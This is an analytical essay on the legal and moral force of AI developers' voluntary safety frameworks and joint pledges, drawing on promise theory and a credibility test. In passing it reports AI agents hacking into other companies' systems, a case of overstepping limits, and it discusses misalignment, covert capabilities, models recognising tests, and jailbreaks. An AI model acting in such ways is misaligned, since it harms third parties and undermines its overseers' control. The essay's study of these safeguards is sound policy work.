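# The legal and public force of AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

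## What AI developers have promised, and in what form

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer medical questions and increasingly operate computers by themselves. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network, and a model acting by itself could cause damage without being told to. Since 2023 the developers have published documents on how they plan to deal with such dangers. These documents describe what the developers test for, what protections they will add if the results are bad and, in some cases, when they would stop.

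For most of the time that AI developers have made public promises about safety, no law required them to. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law required. Some are a single company's policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models, usually called a safety framework. Others are joint pledges, short texts that several companies sign together, usually with a government present.

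### Inside a safety framework

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the first frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic still describes the policy as "a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" on the page where it keeps the policy's versions.

In the version in force in mid-2025, Anthropic had chosen two dangers to track most closely: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research itself, which might make AI advance faster than anyone could make it safe. For each, it set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards or a halt. A model crossed the first weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain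 such a weapon and use it.

Crossing that line required two sets of protection. Anthropic had to make the model's filters and monitoring strong enough to withstand persistent attempts to extract the dangerous help. It also had to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough to stop most would-be thieves, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filters.

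Writers on AI policy call this an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, then the developer will have safeguard Y in place. It appeals partly because people who disagree about when or whether dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do. It is also easy to make, since it requires little of a company until some model gets near X. The commitment includes a promise to stop, because a developer that cannot provide Y must not release a model that can do X, and may have to stop training it.

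The value of such a promise depends on which test shows that a model can do X, who reads the result, what counts as having Y in place, and what happens when the test is inconclusive. The last of these questions soon came up. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for the first weapons threshold. The company had not established that the model had crossed that threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

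Under the 2025 text of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. The board of directors approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Nobody outside Anthropic's own structure could veto either kind of decision.

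Anthropic can rewrite the policy when its board agrees, and does so fairly often. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, six weeks after version 3.3. Anthropic posts each version with its date and a copy marked up to show changes, so outsiders can at least see what has been removed. It also publishes a policy on how staff can report breaches of the framework and how they are protected from retaliation.

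The 2026 versions are less mechanical than the one just described. In version 3.0, issued in February, Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt whatever its competitors did from those it recommended to the whole industry. It also began to put much of the detail in other places, including periodic risk reports, in which the company judges how dangerous its models are at a given date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, covers changes to two thresholds, for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Its first long chapter deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues something its makers did not intend, and has no pass mark. Anthropic instead makes eight numbered claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and uses them to reach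 an overall assessment of the risk. It also lists weak points, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is probably a more honest way to treat a question that no single test can settle, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to, because an argument can be more or less convincing without the company having crossed a set limit.

Anthropic puts dated goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it said there that by 1 January 2027 it would develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The method was to do at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. In the same entry, the company gave itself only "moderate confidence" of success because this was a research problem. Anthropic's *Frontier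 Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, by its own assessment, and took it off the Roadmap two weeks later. Anthropic wrote "we will" but also stated a chance of failure, which makes the commitment closer to a forecast that the company has some power to bring about than to an ordinary promise.

Other developers follow much the same plan but use different terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, set two thresholds for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needed them during development too. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

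METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of these policies called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025 it had entries for twelve developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had publicly agreed to write a framework but had not yet done so. IBM had summarised its existing practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The number of policies was then a fair measure of developers' willingness to publish them, but it has become less reliable because laws in California, New York and the European Union require the largest developers to publish such documents, or soon will.

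### System cards

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting its test results and the safeguards they have added. The developer's safety framework states in advance what the company will have to do if a model reaches a given threshold, and the card reports the results used to judge whether it has. For example, the Claude Opus 4 card describes weapons-related tests after which Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

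System cards and frameworks are different kinds of statement, and the difference matters in a legal dispute. A system card describes a model that already exists, so a claim in it can be false when it is published. A framework is mostly about the company's future conduct, so a company that later breaks its framework may have fully intended to follow it when it was published.

### Joint pledges

The White House announced the first big joint pledge on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. The companies would have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find weaknesses, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their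 models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and build systems to help with problems like disease and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following July. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulation on substantially the same subjects came into force. The text included no way to check compliance and no consequences for companies that fell short.

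The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, went further in one respect, by making the if-then structure a common undertaking. Twenty companies from the United States, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China signed, sixteen at first and four later. Each undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which the six companies on METR's list had still not done by March. Each also undertook to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company set its own thresholds, and again there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

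In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments under a Chinese industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised, in broad terms, to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models' limits and support research on the risks of the most advanced systems. Much of this resembles the earlier Seoul commitments, which Zhipu AI also signed.

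The most prominent American pledge since then is a one-page document that President Trump released after giving technology executives lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The document bears Trump's signature and those of six executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. The Free Press Journal, in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives it as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Stan also writes that the American news outlets Semafor and Politico found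 that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The document opens from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the words that the Free Press Journal quotes, and then asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far it does what its makers intend) during training and deployment. They are to cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
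2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that any faults are put right.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees them.

None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a condition under which a company must stop. The auditor is to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer with modest controls that work could pass.

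Trump called the document "morally binding". According to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, he added that it was "almost like a constitution, in a way" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Duball pointed out the next day, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the announcement came with no mechanism for enforcing the commitments.

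Deadlines followed on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was among them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. The commitment to board review is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance.

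Reporters differ on whether these dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what the consequences of missing one would be, if any. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. Stan's description fits the published terms better. A deadline is useful because it gives outsiders a date on which to check whether a company has kept its pledge, but it does not create a duty to keep it.

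President Macron brought about the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. The list of signatories has since changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that the statement remains open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), had nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI removed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists.

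The developers who signed commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is fairly concrete and covers models the public never sees. The commitment on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements, so a company could arguably keep this promise without changing anything. All the parties, including governments, agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to work towards sharing alerts about serious incidents. They also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in countries without such standards.

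AI firms have signed Macron's Paris Call, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). It sets no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

Another pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, came out in early December. It grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland, and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that stay under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

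Anthropic and OpenAI have signed in Washington, in Paris and for the King. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, while Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington. The companies that did not sign broke no law, and none of these texts sets a penalty for a company that signs and then fails to comply.

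## When a published framework is something the public can rely on

A hospital choosing between AI models, or a minister deciding whether to delay a bill, may rely on a developer's safety framework. Relying on it means acting, or refraining from acting, because one expects the developer to do what the framework says. Whether this is sensible depends on who issued the framework and on whether the sentence being relied on makes a promise, since only some sentences in a framework do.

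### Who speaks for the company

An institutional communication is a statement that an organisation issues in its own name, through its authorised process, to people it expects to act on it. Anthropic's framework easily fits this definition because it carries the company's name, the board approves every change, and Anthropic publishes it for outsiders to read. An employee's post on X about the same subject does not fit, even if the employee is very senior.

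It is harder to say how far the public can rely on a chief executive's statements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on a personal website, listed voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) cited the essay in reporting that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Readers can reasonably take a chief executive's account of what the company has done as the company's own. They have much less basis for judging how long the pause will last, because Anthropic's procedure for amending its framework does not cover an essay.

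In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle points out that anyone who speaks the language can promise to come and see you, but only someone with the right position can excommunicate you or declare war. Binding a company is more like declaring war, because employees can promise anything in their own names but need a position, and often a procedure, to promise in the company's.

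A company can also issue two authorised statements that seem to conflict. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a prospectus amendment of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go. Under the framework, the threshold can count as met if Anthropic merely expects AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, with automation as a plausible main cause. Anthropic therefore based its finding on a forecast, and someone who read only the card would not have known that the company considered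 the threshold met.

### Reports, predictions, intentions and promises

In *How to Do Things with Words*, a set of lectures published in 1962, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people often use words to do something rather than to describe something. Someone who says "I bet you five pounds" has made a bet. Austin put promising, vowing and guaranteeing in a class called commissives, whose point is to commit the speaker to a course of action.

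Searle later worked out what a promise requires. Sacramento State's *What is a Speech Act by John Searle* gives five rules:

1. The speaker talks about a future act of their own.
2. The hearer would prefer the speaker to do it, and the speaker believes this.
3. It is not obvious to both that the speaker would do it anyway.
4. The speaker intends to do it.
5. The words count as taking on an obligation to do it.

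A promise differs from a forecast or a plan because it creates an obligation. The rule against promising what one would obviously do anyway is also useful, because a company that promises to keep doing what its business requires gives the public nothing.

Searle also borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man walks round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, and at the exit their lists are identical. If the detective wrote "bacon" but the man took pork chops, the detective can correct the mistake by changing the word, but a shopper who was supposed to buy bacon cannot correct his by changing his list. Similarly, a developer that misreports a test result should correct the text, but a developer that breaks a promise cannot make up for it by editing the promise.

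Four sentences from Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks show how much this matters. Three come from the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was still current at the start of December.

"We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is a promise because Anthropic controls whether it publishes, outsiders want the reports, nobody could assume they would appear anyway, and the stated interval lets anyone check whether they are on time. The word "will" is not enough to make a statement a promise, since people also use it to make predictions.

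Anthropic's framework sets out what the company thinks every developer should be able to show about models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. A developer should have a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its models will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it expects to "continuously meet" these criteria, but adds that it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. This is a prediction that its safeguards will be enough, so if they are not, Anthropic will have been wrong but will not have broken a promise. It does promise that it "will maintain or improve on" its present protections.

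The sentence "We intend for our Risk Reports to be direct, candid, and informative" states an intention. Austin counted "intend" among the commissive verbs, but Searle objected that saying "I intend" only expresses a state of mind. Someone who sincerely says on Monday that they intend to come to dinner on Friday can change plans on Wednesday without having lied or broken a promise. The statement is false only if the speaker had no such intention when making it.

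The remaining sentence is from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*: "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks they pose. This is better read as a promise, although it is worded as a report of what OpenAI does and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue for that reading. A customer who reads that a restaurant does not serve raw chicken expects that to be true tomorrow too, and OpenAI put its sentence in a document about how it will treat future models. OpenAI also apparently regards such sentences as commitments, because in the same list it describes working with experts to build confidence "that we are meeting our commitments". However, OpenAI decides what counts as "sufficiently".

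A company can also say that a promise is not binding. Anthropic does this for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its policy calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", though it promises to grade its progress on them openly. Much of what Anthropic firmly promises is likewise to publish, log, brief, disclose and review. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) calls a safety framework "a promise about later documentation", which fits the 2026 policy well. About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review will not assess whether the results were safe.

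The wording also affects who seems to be responsible. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 safety-related documents from three chatbot companies using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language sets up authority and blame. The companies spread responsibility across themselves, their users and governments, and left it unclear who would answer for a failure. They presented risk as large and urgent, to be managed by constant monitoring and gradual release, and governance as a matter for internal committees, with selective calls for regulation. The paper concludes that such language makes the companies look like careful stewards while keeping outside oversight limited. The method depends heavily on interpretation, the researchers set out to be critical, and a reading of documents cannot show how the public understood them.

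Samadi compared the frameworks themselves and found them more definite about who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide and may accept any risk that remains after safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. This is compatible with De and colleagues' account, because a company can name the person who decides without giving outsiders a way to hold that person to account.

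### Assurance and trust

If a sentence in a framework is a promise, the reason promises bind affects what the developer owes when it wants to do something else. Philosophers disagree about that reason. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, distinguishes the view that the duty comes from a useful social practice, whose rules everyone should keep, from the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

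In T. M. Scanlon's theory, the point of a promise is assurance. Under what he calls Principle F, if I deliberately assure you that I will do something, knowing that you want the assurance, and we both understand all this, then I must do it unless you release me or I have some special justification. His other principles cover weaker cases, in which I have merely led you to expect something. In those cases, as Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explains, instead of doing what you expect, I may warn you that you are mistaken about what I intend.

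One of Scanlon's examples, the Guilty Secret, shows that reliance cannot fully explain why breaking a promise wrongs someone. You know an embarrassing story about a man, and he gets you to promise not to tell it. He would have behaved no differently if you had refused. If you tell the story, you have still wronged him, although he did nothing in reliance on your word.

The best-known objection is that the theory is circular. You can feel assured that I will keep my word only if you think I have a reason to, but that reason is supposed to be my obligation, which does not exist until you are assured. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge but objects that the theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. The same worry arises for companies, because on a strict assurance view, a developer that had broken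 its word so often that nobody believed it would no longer owe anybody anything, which seems backwards.

In practice, outsiders can avoid this circle if they have reasons to expect a developer to keep its commitments whether or not it is obliged to. For example, an auditor would notice a breach, or a customer would leave over one.

Such grounds support reliance, but not necessarily trust. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as reliance on another person's good will. People can also rely on someone's habits or fears without trusting them. Her example is Kant, whose daily routine was so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. Someone who expects a developer to keep its framework because a breach would be expensive is relying on the developer without trusting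 it, and for a regulator or a hospital that may be enough. Trust becomes important where nobody can check what a developer does, which is the case for much of what happens inside an AI company.

### What the developer owes, and to whom

The argument that a developer owes the public something when it publishes a framework goes like this:

1. The developer speaks as an institution.
2. It invites people to rely on what it publishes.
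3. It is reasonable for them to do so.
4. Some of them act differently as a result.
5. So the developer owes the public performance, or timely notice of a change.

Companies bind themselves by contract every day, which is a reason to think they can also make promises, even though a company has no conscience and the people who wrote the text may have left by the time it matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who allowed that institutions as well as people can have the power to take on obligations. Raz added that the value of this power needs a somewhat different explanation for institutions, since for people it consists in control over their own lives. A plausible explanation is that nobody could plan around an organisation with changing staff unless its statements still held after the people who made them had left. If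 so, staff turnover is a reason to hold a company to its published text.

Developers clearly invite reliance. In an update before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments" it had made at earlier summits, and it would have little reason to tell governments this if it did not want them to count on it. It is harder to say whom the commitments are owed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the duty not to harm is owed to everyone, but a promisor has a duty only to those who received the promise. H. L. A. Hart thought that a promise gives the other party a kind of authority over the promisor's conduct. The holder of such authority can normally give it up and release the promisor, but nobody can do this on behalf of the public.

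Part of this objection has a good answer. Someone who puts up a poster offering a reward for a lost dog promises the money to whoever brings the dog back, without knowing who that will be. A framework can likewise be a promise to whoever has reason to act on it, and the governments at the Seoul summit were specific recipients. The point about release still holds, however. A developer that needed everyone's consent to change its framework could never change it, so it is more sensible to require notice than consent.

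The developer's right to amend its framework is also the main reason to doubt that people can reasonably rely on it. OpenAI and Anthropic each call their framework "a living document", so readers who know the text may change have little reason to complain when it does. But a right to amend a rule doesn't include a right to ignore it while it is in force. In effect, the developer has promised either to do what the framework says or to announce that it won't, and people can rely on that promise. Its value depends on how much notice the developer gives. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it may give no advance notice. That matters little to a customer who can switch suppliers in an afternoon, but a legislature that dropped a bill two years ago, relying on the framework, may need two more years to pass one.

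Probably fewer than one user in a thousand has opened one of these frameworks, but some people read them closely. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to AI's abilities or to researchers' productivity. A few readers may be enough for the public to rely on a framework if others depend on those readers, as patients depend on a hospital's purchasing staff and voters on a minister's advisers.

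Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, partly support this reply but also show its limits. They argue that ordinary people are subject to AI systems they do not choose, usually without noticing, and cannot assess each one. These people can reasonably trust AI only if they can trust the system of rules, sanctions and enforcement around it, and documents that outsiders can audit are an important part of that system. Where the system is missing, they think the public has good reason not to trust AI. On this view, a framework can reach the public through expert readers, but only if those readers can check what the company has done and have some power to act on what they find.

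A developer has a duty to those who rely on its framework because it invited them to do so; reliance alone would not create one. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk, but he owed them nothing because he had not offered his services as a clock. Some philosophers would limit the developer's duty to preventing losses from reliance, so that a timely warning always discharges it, while Scanlon would require the developer to do what it had given a real assurance of doing. Both sides can accept the conclusion as stated, because a developer that has openly reserved the right to change its mind has only given an assurance that it will either perform or give notice. The conclusion applies only to a framework's promises, not to its predictions and intentions, which is a substantial restriction.

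### Five conditions for reasonable reliance

The replies to these objections work only if certain things are true of the framework and its surroundings. They give five conditions for reasonable reliance:

1. **Specific wording.** The text must let a reader tell performance from breach. "Every 3-6 months" passes, and "sufficiently" does not unless the company has explained somewhere what would be sufficient.
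2. **Authority to bind the company.** Whoever issued the statement must have had the power to commit the organisation, and it must take comparable authority to withdraw it.
3. **Stability or notice of change.** Either the text stays as it is for as long as people need to rely on it, or the company gives warning early enough for them to adjust.
4. **Outside verification.** Someone whom the developer does not control must be able to find out whether it did what it promised.
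5. **A cost for breach.** The developer must stand to lose something that matters to it.

Wording comes first in practice, because nobody can check a commitment that has no definite content or punish a breach of it. Verification and consequences also depend on each other. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would admit assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their presence makes it more likely that someone outside the company will learn of a breach, but that discourages breaches only if discovery has consequences.

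How fully a framework must meet the conditions depends on what those relying on it have at stake. A journalist who wants to know when to look for the next risk report needs only specific wording and a decent record. A government considering relying on the framework instead of legislating needs all five conditions to hold for years.

### A test of credibility

A credible commitment is one that others have reason to believe because breaking it would leave the maker worse off than keeping it. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that the bonds of words are too weak to restrain ambition and avarice without the fear of some coercive power. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses game theory to make a related point: a statement of commitment signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such statements reliably act on them. A statement that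 requires little change in behaviour is easy for a company to make without that intent.

Let C be what it costs the developer to keep a promise, including the profit it gives up. Let p be the probability that someone detects a breach, and L the loss that the developer would then suffer in fines, customers, staff and reputation. A developer that breaks the promise saves C and can expect to lose p × L. The promise is credible if

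p × L > C.

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a model until its safeguards pass a test. With invented numbers, waiting would cost it $600 million, and it would lose $1.5 billion if outsiders learned that it had released the model early. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected loss from a breach is 0.3 × $1.5 billion = $450 million. That is less than the cost of waiting, so the promise is not credible. If the company lets in auditors who raise the chance of detection to 60%, the expected loss rises to $900 million and the promise is credible. The break-even probability is the cost of waiting divided by the loss if detected, which here is 40%.

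Now suppose a competitor is about to release a similar model and the cost of waiting doubles to $1.2 billion. The break-even probability rises to 80%, and the promise stops being credible even though its wording is unchanged. If C had risen above L, even certain detection would not have made the promise credible.

The developer also has the right to amend its promise openly. If the bad publicity from doing so would cost it $200 million, amending is cheaper than waiting and cheaper than the expected loss from breaking the promise secretly, so a company that looked only at money would amend. A promise that the developer can amend is therefore credible only if C is smaller than both p × L and the cost of an open retreat. Developers under pressure are therefore likely to rewrite their frameworks more often than they secretly break them. That is better for outsiders, who at least know that the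 promise has changed, but they still lose the protection they were counting on.

Nobody outside a company can measure these quantities well, though one occasionally becomes visible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing overhead. C is small while no model is near a framework's thresholds, so a company's conduct in the framework's early years is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Its conduct once the thresholds start to bind is much better evidence. OpenAI's conditions changed on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

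The test also assumes that a company cares only about its losses. Even when a promise fails the test, some people who run AI companies may keep it because they think that is right. Outsiders who count on this should know that they are trusting the company in Baier's sense.

### Harmless breaches, absent readers and announced changes

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and listed several lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In some tests it had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

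A delay of three days that hurts nobody is still a breach, though a trivial one. Most skipped inspections harm nobody, and a rule that counted only the harmful ones would excuse nearly all of them, so promises about precautions cannot matter only because of losses to those who rely on them. The omitted techniques are more serious, because weak testing can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the omission. That Anthropic published the list counts in its favour. It responded to the missed deadline partly by lengthening the interval to six months, on the ground that rushed tests were worse tests. This may well have been a sensible rule for the future, but the earlier tests were still late.

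If a hospital buys a model because its purchasing officer read the developer's promises about safeguards, the officer has relied on those promises partly on behalf of patients who have never seen the framework. The developer could have foreseen this, so if it breaks the promises, it seems fair to say that it has let the patients down too. If a model harms a stranger and nobody who read the framework made any decision that affected the stranger, the promises have no bearing on the stranger's complaint. That complaint may still be serious, but it rests on the duty not to harm people, which the developer would have had even if it had published nothing. Whether a court would hear either complaint is a separate question, because the law has its own tests of reliance.

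An announced change is the hardest of these cases, because the developer has done what it reserved the right to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in February 2026, moved such standards to its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It explained that the world might end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones went on, but added that this situation had not yet arisen. Version 3.0 still promises delays, but only under certain conditions. For example, Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

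Anthropic announced the change, published the new text and gave its reasons, so it did not break its word when it stopped following the old text. But the new version took effect on the day of the announcement. Anyone who had relied on the earlier commitment to make a decision that was hard to reverse got an explanation but no time to adjust. For those people the notice was not timely, and Anthropic arguably owed them a transition period.

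Notice can also fail when readers cannot tell what a revision has removed. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) quotes Adler as saying that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad on the whole that the company had updated the document. OpenAI had published the new text, but someone who had relied on the old requirement would have had to compare the two versions, or happen to see Adler's post, to learn that it was gone.

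## How specific and how stable the published texts are

Anyone can judge two of the conditions for reasonable reliance, specific wording and stability, by reading a framework's current version and comparing it with the old ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of twelve developers.

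### Scores for twelve frameworks

The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer looks for risks, how it measures them and decides how much risk to accept, what safeguards it will use, and who makes and checks the decisions. The researchers scored each developer on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and published the passages and reasoning behind each score so that a company can dispute individual scores.

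Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 51%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

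The scores in the bottom row are low even for a hypothetical company that combines every developer's best ideas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that nobody has yet developed good methods for analysing these risks, whereas developers could borrow governance practices from other industries. That makes low governance scores harder to excuse. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything like an executive in charge of risk.

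Most of the companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. They mostly addressed loss of control, where a model escapes human direction, by describing research they hoped to do.

A framework with exact wording can still score low, because many of the criteria penalise omissions. An exact promise can also be inadequate. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they had to use judgement. They also found a good deal of vague wording. Most developers wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as large as pausing development, and many promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them. The researchers concluded that the frameworks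 may be better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to letting outsiders hold them to account. The scores date from December 2025, so Anthropic's 34% is for a text it has since replaced.

### One danger, two wordings

OpenAI has published two frameworks that treat the same danger very differently. The first, the Preparedness Framework, is voluntary. OpenAI published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Both describe, in nearly identical words, a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

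The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An outsider can ask whether OpenAI has declared a model Critical, whether it has specified the safeguards, and whether development stopped in between. These questions have definite answers, though OpenAI may be the only one who knows whether development stopped.

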